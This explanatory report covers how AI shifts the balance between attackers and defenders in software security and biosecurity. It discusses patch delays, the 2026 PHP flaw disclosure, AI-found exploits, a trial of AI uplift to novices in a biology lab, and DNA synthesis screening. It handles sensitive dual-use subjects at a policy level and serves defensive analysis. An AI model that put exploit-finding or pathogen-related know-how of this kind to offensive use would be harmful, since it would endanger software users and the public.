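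Software makers can shorten the part of the gap they control. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. But a week is several times longer than GLM-5.3 needed, and faster releases leave less time for testing, when a faulty update to a browser with 200 million users could do a lot of damage even without an attacker.

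### Installing the patch

Browsers mostly update themselves, but in many organisations an administrator has to test an update against the other software in use and then find a time to restart the machines.

Annual reports by Verizon and Mandiant are the usual sources on how long organisations take to install patches and how long attackers take to exploit flaws. Verizon's 2026 report found that the median time to finish installing a patch rose from 32 days to 43. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the average time before attackers exploited a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven days in 2025 (both cited in The Costa Rica News, 2026).

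Accounts of the Mandiant figure conflict, and some give it as minus seven days. The average can be negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. If attacks typically start within a week after the patch, an organisation that patches quickly can do so before many of them begin. If they typically start a week before it, patching quickly helps only against later attackers. Either way, the figure covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority, so not every flaw is dangerous for the 36 days between the two reports' figures.

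Suppose that half of all machines with a flaw have the patch after 43 days, and that the rest keep getting it at the same proportional rate. The share still exposed after t days is then 0.5^(t/43).

| Days after release | Share still exposed | Share still exposed if the median were halved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 80% |
| 30 | 62% | 38% |
| 90 | 23% | 5.5% |
| 180 | 5.5% | 0.3% |

In this example, installing patches twice as fast makes a large difference after three months but very little in the first week. The PaperCut attacker, who started four days after the advisory, would have found about 94 per cent of machines still unpatched with the longer median patching time and 88 per cent with the shorter one.

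These figures are estimates. Verizon's median is the time an organisation takes to finish patching, and many of its machines will have the patch earlier. The patching rate is also unlikely to be constant. Careful organisations patch in the first few days and the rest tend to be slower, so the share still unpatched after six months could be well above 5.5 per cent.

### PHP, from 2024 to November 2026

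The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how all these delays can add up. About 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a language that runs on web servers. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

In 2024, while fixing problems found by an outside audit, one of those contractors noticed that PHP could behave dangerously when it ran out of memory. Nobody could find a way to attack it, so the developers prioritised clearer problems. They discussed several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or forcing the makers of add-ons to rewrite their code. According to @IT, the group wanted consensus, could not choose between the options and let the work stall. The group has since called this an organisational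 failure.

On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the Foundation's request. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported that the old problem could let an outsider run code on a server without a password. OpenAI's researchers reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found another route on 24 August, and OpenAI found a further one on 18 September.

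The developers' decision to leave the flaw alone for two years made sense if attackers were no better than the people who had examined it. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher told WIRED that the flaw had been of no use to an attacker, "at least, not a human one". Many programs probably have old weaknesses that somebody once examined and judged too hard to exploit. AI makes those judgements unreliable, and reviewing them adds work for the same few people.

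The repair took 71 days from the August report, about five times Anthropic's two-week average. OpenAI attributed the long repair time to the major changes PHP's core needed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Calif had used AI to find an exploitable flaw in less than two weeks, but AI could not determine which existing websites the developers should be willing to break.

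A repair that long could overrun the shorter deadlines that some finders want. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the usual 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws reported from 1 January 2027, with a possible 14-day extension. Under that timetable, the details of the PHP flaw could have become public on 24 September, almost four weeks before the fix. The policy allows for exceptionally complex repairs, so Anthropic might have waited longer. Supporters of short deadlines argue that an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime, and the PHP case gives this argument some support. Calif and OpenAI reported the flaw on the same day, but they were partners examining the same program, so their reports are weak evidence of how often unconnected finders would make the same discovery. Wiz's report 13 days later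 is stronger evidence.

The developers planned to release the repair at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the Foundation's account of what happened instead, with all times in UTC:

- **20 October, about 15:00.** The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to spread on forums and social media, with a wrong release time. No technical details have leaked.
- **20 October, 19:30.** The PHP project announces that a fix is coming and brings the release forward by a day.
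- **20 October, about 20:00.** Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working. It deletes the video, but copies spread.
- **21 October, 07:41.** Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix in advance, publishes repaired software more than six hours early. Attackers can now study the fix while most users cannot install it.
- **21 October, 14:00.** The PHP project releases the official fix.

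Some of this was misunderstanding. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one man who posted the catalogue numbers apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive defended his company's early release, saying he had consulted other researchers and had made the fix available to everyone, not just customers. That helped people who could install it at once but put everyone who had to wait at greater risk. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the rules on who may share such information are not legally binding and work only because the participants follow them. A six-hour lapse mattered less when attackers needed weeks to learn anything from a fix.

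The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. America's National Security Agency told organisations that could not patch at once to take their websites offline, and Britain took down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution.

It is less clear whether anyone exploited the flaws before the release. Amazon's decoy systems recorded attempts about four days before it, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, says there was no reported exploitation before the fix. Both could be right if the early attempts failed, but Amazon's evidence suggests that attackers may already have known about the flaws.

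The first confirmed successful attacks hit decoy servers that a researcher had set up, as Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports. From 30 October, attackers used the flaws against real victims' Check Point security gateways, gaining hidden access and in some cases installing destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers also broke into a network affiliated with the American government, and that a security company identified dozens of compromised firewalls.

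Three weeks after the release, attackers had made millions of attempts but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. The number was low partly because an attacker who wants full control of a server has to know exactly which build of PHP it runs. Cloudflare had also protected its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the announcement. But break-ins are often discovered only weeks or months later, so the count will probably rise. So far, the PHP case is much stronger evidence that repairs are slow than that the flaw caused great harm.

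This case was also fortunate because the people who found the flaws wanted to fix them. Goldstein of Vanderbilt University calls it "pretty much the best-case scenario" in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. If a criminal with a capable open-weight model had found the flaws first, the developers would have had to do 71 days of work while attacks were under way.

Two days after the October release, the PHP project disclosed a related flaw. It judged the flaw exploitable only in unusual set-ups, told users which feature to switch off, and left the repair for its next regular release on 19 November. That release fixed 18 flaws, seven of them critical. An administrator who had worked through the night in October had to update everything again four weeks later.

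### Who patches last

The security company Censys has tried to count the servers still vulnerable to the October flaws. Its count fell by roughly a million a day, from about 45.7 million to around 29 million by the time Tom's Hardware published *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). At that pace, fewer than 20 million would have been left by 19 November, but Cybernews reported that day that more than half of some 50 million servers were still unpatched. If the counts are comparable, patching had slowed within about three weeks.

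The totals are rough. Other estimates of exposed machines range from two million to just over five million, perhaps because one machine can host many services. Most servers do not reveal their PHP version, and some that look out of date have received the fix in another form. The slowdown is more informative than the totals, and is to be expected if the organisations still unpatched at the end differ from those that patched early.

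Many websites run versions of PHP the developers no longer support. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that over a third of PHP websites have no official fix, while Tom's Hardware says that 73 per cent of installations were past the end of support. Volunteers and companies adapted the fix for many old versions, but website owners have to know that these adapted fixes exist. Moving to a supported version can mean rewriting parts of the site, which may be beyond a small business whose web designer left years ago.

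Some PHP users cannot install the fix themselves. Customers whose websites share a server must wait for their hosting company to install it. PHP is also built into firewalls, storage devices and other equipment whose owners may not know it is there. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) urges all users to update immediately, but owners of these devices must wait for the manufacturer to issue its own update.

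This problem is worse in industrial systems. The computers that run a waterworks or a production line may have to work day and night, so the operator can install updates only during a planned shutdown. If a plant shuts down once a year, a patch that comes out at a random time waits six months on average. The operator may also need the equipment maker's approval first, since an update that stops a pump can do more damage than most intruders would. Many operators rely instead on keeping these systems off the internet, which makes slow patching much less dangerous unless someone has connected the control room to the office network.

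Small organisations are slow to patch because they often have nobody whose job is to read security advisories. They are also the sort of company that, according to Murphy and Stone, invests in security only after an attack. But they are not always worse off than large ones. A shop that rents its website from a competent provider may get a patch within hours without knowing about it, while a large company spends weeks testing the same patch. Organisations that run their own servers with nobody to maintain them are most at risk.

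## Biological threats and the slower pace of physical defences

Unlike software patches, most defences against disease are physical goods, such as vaccines, tests, masks and air filters, that people have to make, ship and use properly. This is one reason many people consider biology the harder case, although far fewer people have attempted biological attacks than cyberattacks.

Another reason is that some pathogens spread by themselves. A criminal who breaks into one company usually has to attack the next one separately, but a contagious disease can spread further without any more effort from the person who released it. If cases double every week, 100 cases become about 1.6 million in 14 weeks. Toxins and non-contagious bacteria harm only the people they reach directly, so fears of a global catastrophe are mainly about contagious agents.

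Even modest help to attackers could matter, because one success might be enough. Suppose that ten groups try to start an outbreak and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If AI made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 13 per cent. If AI also doubled the number of groups, it would rise to about 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

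### What AI could add

An AI model could explain published research to an attacker, help plan the work and suggest why an experiment had failed. It could also operate biological design tools, programs that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some of this design work by themselves. More people can therefore use the tools, and experts can try far more designs. In early examples of AI directing experiments, people still did the physical work.

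Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used generative AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced viruses that killed their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect people. Specialists built and tested them, so the result is better evidence of what AI adds to an expert team than of what it adds to a beginner.

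*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the relevant field would mostly use it to work faster and troubleshoot. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, similarly says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI amplifies expertise in organisations that already have laboratories and scientists, but does not remove the need for it.

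### The laboratory trial of novices

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

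The participants had five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. They had no instructions on how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The trial mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

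Only four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Almost everyone had expected more successes and a clear benefit from AI:

| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

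They therefore also pooled the results from all five tasks, and estimated that a person with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, a range that includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. But other results also suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups still rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

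The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask other people for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the result as proof that the real obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a later analysis that complicates this view. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went through participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice that needs a computer but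 no manual skill.

According to the original figures, 56 participants with AI had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

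So the models' bad advice was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. But 17 of the 29 people whose plans were sound still failed. Better advice would probably have helped more people succeed without removing the need for skill, but nobody has yet shown how many more.

Tests done only on computers give much larger estimates of how much AI helps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Earlier planning studies by OpenAI and RAND found little or no benefit, but they used much older models.

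A model's high score on such tests does not guarantee that people using it will succeed in the laboratory. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Most participants in the trial failed even though they could use o3.

### What developers say about 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

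In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later placed Claude Opus 5 and, "with some uncertainty", Mythos 5.1 between the two thresholds. For general release, it makes more strongly safeguarded versions of its most capable models, under the name Fable, because people could misuse the models' abilities in biology to create dangerous weapons, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

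These findings concern newer models than the trial did, so they do not contradict it. They also do not measure how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory. When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it is partly deciding which safeguards to apply, and it may reasonably do that before the evidence is conclusive.

Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 is harder, because a test would have to show whether the model can stand in for a leading scientist. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May, before Mythos 5 came out. Outside checks are also needed because a company that wants to sell a model has an interest in which side of the threshold it falls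 on.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with people, without laboratory work, that compared how much the company's Beam model and Kimi K3 could help a novice. Attackers can already download Kimi K3, so the comparison helps show what a new release would add. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until somebody publishes results from a large laboratory trial, the main laboratory evidence on novices will be about models from mid-2025.

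### Do skill, materials and intent matter more than knowledge?

Many specialists doubt that a lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, the Australian security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro distinguishes between having the instructions and being able to carry them out. According to the article, an attacker would still need some professional skill, as well as equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. That much money would stop some individuals but few organised groups.

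Past attacks give the sceptics some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to kill people with biological agents failed. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who had the skill and access that outsiders lack.

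SecureBio's scientists think people rely too much on this barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But very few participants in either group completed the whole core sequence, so learning one basic skill does not reliably predict whether someone can finish a long project.

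The objection is strongest for complete beginners. It is weaker for a trained biologist who has a laboratory and lacks only knowledge of a neighbouring field, since AI could supply that knowledge. Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for manual skill too.

Lack of intent also protects people. Someone who wants money has little use for a pandemic, and a contagious disease would soon reach the attacker's own supporters. The known cases of suspicious AI use are ambiguous. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists outside the United States had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts, but legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. In India, police investigated an alleged plot whose suspects had consulted chatbots about a toxin, but it is unclear whether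 the answers helped them. AI might supply the intent itself, but this is still hypothetical. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* attempts to combine these considerations. Forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expect materials, intent and other obstacles to offset much of the extra skill. But doubling the risk of an outbreak that could kill millions of people would still be serious.

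### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies or make it themselves on benchtop machines. Companies that screen orders look for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and check who the customer is. Screening can stop an attack before it starts, but governments have been slow to require it.

Researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010 and moved in 2023 to make screening a condition of federal research funding, but a new executive order set that requirement aside in 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. The United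 States will have taken 17 years to get from voluntary guidance to a requirement with independent checks and penalties.

Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The government's standards institute, NIST, will test the screening systems, whereas the old rules relied on companies to vouch for themselves. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

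*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a report by the journal *Science* that describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only in the United States, leave older benchtop machines in use and don't cover ways of making a dangerous pathogen without using synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but isn't sure NIST will get the money to do its part.

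Even the advocates' targets would leave gaps that an attacker could use. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to those that screen, an attacker who picked a provider at random would face effective screening about 72 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew which providers did not screen would go to one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers from finding out which providers are lax.

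AI can help both attackers and defenders. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. Software makers then updated their products, and the updated products caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening software can improve as quickly as other software, but the defence also depends on passing laws, replacing old machines and persuading reluctant suppliers to join, which AI cannot do.

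Political support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to follow them to sell in the United States.

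### Detecting an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the response cannot start until somebody notices the outbreak. The first known Covid patients fell ill in December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981. A disease that takes a long time to cause symptoms can therefore spread much further before the response begins than one that quickly puts many people in hospital.

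When cases double every week, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner means the response starts with a quarter as many cases. AI could help by picking out an unfamiliar genetic sequence in samples from sewage or hospital patients, or by noticing an unusual pattern of illness. But somebody has to collect and sequence the samples first, and officials have to act on the warning. In *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors the world's readiness, reported "persistent weaknesses in early detection" during a series of outbreaks in 2025.

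### Protective equipment and cleaner air

A good respirator filters out particles whether or not anybody has identified the virus they carry. Ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can also reduce the spread of many airborne diseases. These measures are especially useful while people wait for a vaccine. If they slow an outbreak so that cases double every two weeks instead of every week, 100 cases become 12,800 in 14 weeks instead of 1.6 million. They can even stop an outbreak if they reduce transmission enough. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, the outbreak shrinks once transmission falls by more than 60 per cent.

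Protective equipment is hard to produce during an emergency because everyone wants it at once. On 3 March 2020, just over a month after declaring Covid an international emergency, the World Health Organization asked manufacturers to increase production by 40 per cent to meet demand. Buildings change more slowly. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that sets widely used ventilation standards, did not publish its first standard for controlling infectious aerosols until mid-2023.

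AI might design better filters or identify where in a building they would help most, but it will not do much to speed up manufacturing or installation. Governments can avoid most of that delay by stockpiling equipment and improving buildings in advance, though these measures offer much less protection against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

### Vaccines and treatments

IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes the 100 Days Mission as an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The University of Oxford describes a less demanding goal, which is to have these products ready for production by then. Under that goal, manufacturing and delivery would take further time before the products protected anyone. The 100 days also exclude any time the disease spends spreading undetected.

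Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine, the fastest developed for Covid, on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Design took very little of that time. Moderna settled on its own vaccine's design within days and gave it to the first trial volunteer about nine weeks later. Most of the remaining months went on trials and manufacturing.

AI can speed up vaccine design, which was already fast for Covid, though it might save much more time with a pathogen for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine. It could also help researchers choose doses, recruit volunteers and run factories. But it cannot make the body develop immunity sooner or reveal in a week a side effect that takes two months to appear. A trial also needs enough infections among its volunteers to show that the vaccine works, unless regulators accept indirect evidence such as antibody levels.

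Delivery added another long delay. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose of a Covid vaccine. Health Policy Watch reports that IPPS considers the 100-day goal impossible in many regions.

Treatments can arrive sooner if doctors already have a suitable drug. In June 2020, a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap and familiar steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill Covid patients. Paxlovid, a new antiviral pill, did not get American authorisation until December 2021. To avoid such a wait, the 100 Days Mission aimed to have two antiviral therapies for each high-risk family of viruses ready for mid- or late-stage trials by 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Pandemic Preparedness Report Reveals Lack of Investment in Therapeutics and Vaccines*.

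Defenders do not always have to wait for an attack before they prepare. Researchers can test vaccines and drugs for whole families of viruses, and manufacturers can keep factories ready to switch between products. But this work needs funding even when there is no attack or outbreak. IPPS's *Fifth Implementation Report* describes sharp budget cuts and the closure of major American programmes, which disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines. There is also some new funding. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, will use AI to support research on medicines and vaccines and will try to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

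### A window or a lasting advantage for attackers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity already favours offence. If so, that advantage could last, because a defence against one pathogen may be useless against the next. An attacker could respond to a vaccine by switching to a different agent, and developers would then have to run new trials and produce new doses. If AI made it easy to design new agents, attackers could repeatedly create threats faster than anyone could test vaccines for them.

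No one has shown that attackers can use AI to design an effective pathogen. An agent designed on a computer may not survive or spread in people, and its designers cannot test it openly. But if they succeeded, and defenders needed a separate vaccine for every pathogen, the attackers' advantage could well be permanent, because AI speeds up design much more than it speeds up trials.

Defenders also have measures that don't depend on the pathogen. Respirators, cleaner air and better-prepared hospitals would help against many diseases, including natural ones, so they would be worth having even if nobody attempted an attack. This is why Gronvall sees DNA screening as only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. In the three-date model, governments can start on such measures long before a dangerous capability appears. Sella Nevo of RAND told Hindustan Times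 that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now", meaning the time left to prepare.

The window can close even if attackers keep their advantage. Starting an outbreak might always cost far less than preventing or containing one, as may have been true before AI, but the window closes if the risk returns to its pre-AI level. Broad defences could achieve that by making attacks rarer and outbreaks smaller, even if no vaccine ever arrived in time for the first cases. The technical obstacles seem smaller than the political one of continuing to fund protection in years without a pandemic.

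## How long the window could last and whether it closes

Attackers may have a lasting advantage in some parts of biology. In software, the reasons to expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually are stronger, because the owner of a program can change it and copying a repair takes almost no effort. But people who expect this seldom say when it will happen. Most of their estimates are for when attackers will get the tools, which is when the window opens.

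### Why defenders may win in software

A software company can search its own source code before anyone else has a copy of the program. If a model finds a flaw then, the company can fix it without issuing a patch that attackers could study and users would have to install. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier imagines this becoming a routine stage of development, with companies automatically repairing flaws before release.

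Programs already in use are harder to protect, but repairs to them last. Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that a defender who patches a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever". If the number of flaws is limited, attackers eventually run short of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. "There's only so many bugs to find," he said, and he expected companies to use models like Mythos to rewrite their code more securely.

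Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives the most detailed version of the argument. Finding flaws used to take so much skilled labour that attackers and defenders could each examine only a small part of the world's software, and seldom the same part. Suppose each side examines a random 5 per cent and finds every flaw there. Defenders then miss 95 per cent of the flaws that attackers find. If AI lets defenders examine 90 per cent, they miss only 10 per cent. Chauvin calls this a move from sparse to dense search.

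He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. If he is right, the old severe flaws left for future models to find in those programs number only 25 to 43 per cent of those already found. He reasons that nobody had searched most of these programs before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone who reads the right code. He makes exceptions for some kinds of flaw, such as those that depend on the exact timing of events. He can't measure the share, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

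Safer programming languages could also reduce the number of new flaws. Many serious flaws arise because languages such as C let a program write outside its own area of memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, but according to LWN, a news site about Linux, the industry's shift to them is "slow going". Even a complete shift would not remove every flaw of this kind, because software that works directly with hardware has to switch off the language's protections in places. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in one such place, in cloud software, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

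### How far the fuzzer comparison holds

Anthropic's precedent is the fuzzer, a tool for finding software flaws that people once feared would help attackers and that software makers now use routinely. The comparison is sound in one important way, because although anyone can use such a tool to find flaws, only defenders can use it to remove them from every copy of a program.

AI may even suit defenders better than fuzzers did. Chauvin points out that setting up a fuzzer for each program takes so much work that many critical programs have had very little of their code tested. Attackers can look up which parts of an open-source program the fuzzers reach and search the parts they miss. A model needs far less preparation, so defenders can use it on the neglected parts as well.

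However, fuzzers did not find every flaw, even in programs where people used them heavily. FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues think attackers would struggle to exploit the flaw, so it is weak evidence that FFmpeg was unsafe, but it is better evidence that people can test a program for years with one generation of tools and still leave flaws that the next generation finds.

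The comparison with fuzzers is weakest after somebody finds a flaw. A fuzzer only makes a program crash, and an expert then has to turn the crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview can both find the flaw and write the exploit. Chauvin expects AI's ability to find flaws to favour defenders in the end, but its ability to write exploits to favour attackers for as long as they have flaws to exploit. Exploits do help defenders somewhat, because a working one proves to a maintainer that a flaw is real and worth fixing quickly. Fuzzers also offer no precedent for AI agents' ability to carry out the break-in itself.

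AI also differs from earlier security tools in cost. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) observes that most automated security tools have needed little computing power, so defenders could afford to use them widely. The best AI models need much more. If an organisation depends on 500 programs and a thorough search of each costs $20,000, searching them all costs $10 million, while an attacker can search just one for $20,000. The problem is smaller for popular software, because one search can protect every user. It is worst for programs an organisation wrote for its own use, since nobody else will pay to search them.

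The history of fuzzers is a good reason to expect defenders to benefit from AI. It is a poor guide to how long that will take, because when fuzzers were new, attackers could not produce a working exploit within hours of a patch.

### Why the window might stay open

AI is also producing new code. Schneier expects a lot of "instant software", which AI writes on demand for one person or organisation. Attackers usually cannot examine such a program, and if the owner deletes it after a day, its flaws disappear with it. But he expects much of this software to stay on networks for a long time, and some to end up in shared libraries that attackers can download.

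Better models may also keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports how Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, saw the prospects when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. His optimistic case was that there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" that defenders can find and fix, and his pessimistic case was that every new model will reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined.

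Firefox offers some evidence that an AI search can miss most of a program's flaws. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser, and Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Two months later, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, about 12 times as many. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the better model and Mozilla's own much-improved methods for directing models and filtering the results. Running Opus 4.6 again with the new methods would show how much of the increase came from the better model.

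Even the second search may have missed some flaws. In Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox that autumn, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 found and exploited a flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla had missed it in its work with Mythos Preview, unless the flaw was introduced in newer code.

Some old equipment rarely or never gets updates. Attackers can learn how to break into it from a patch for software it shares with newer machines. More searching for flaws therefore makes old equipment less safe until somebody replaces or disconnects it.

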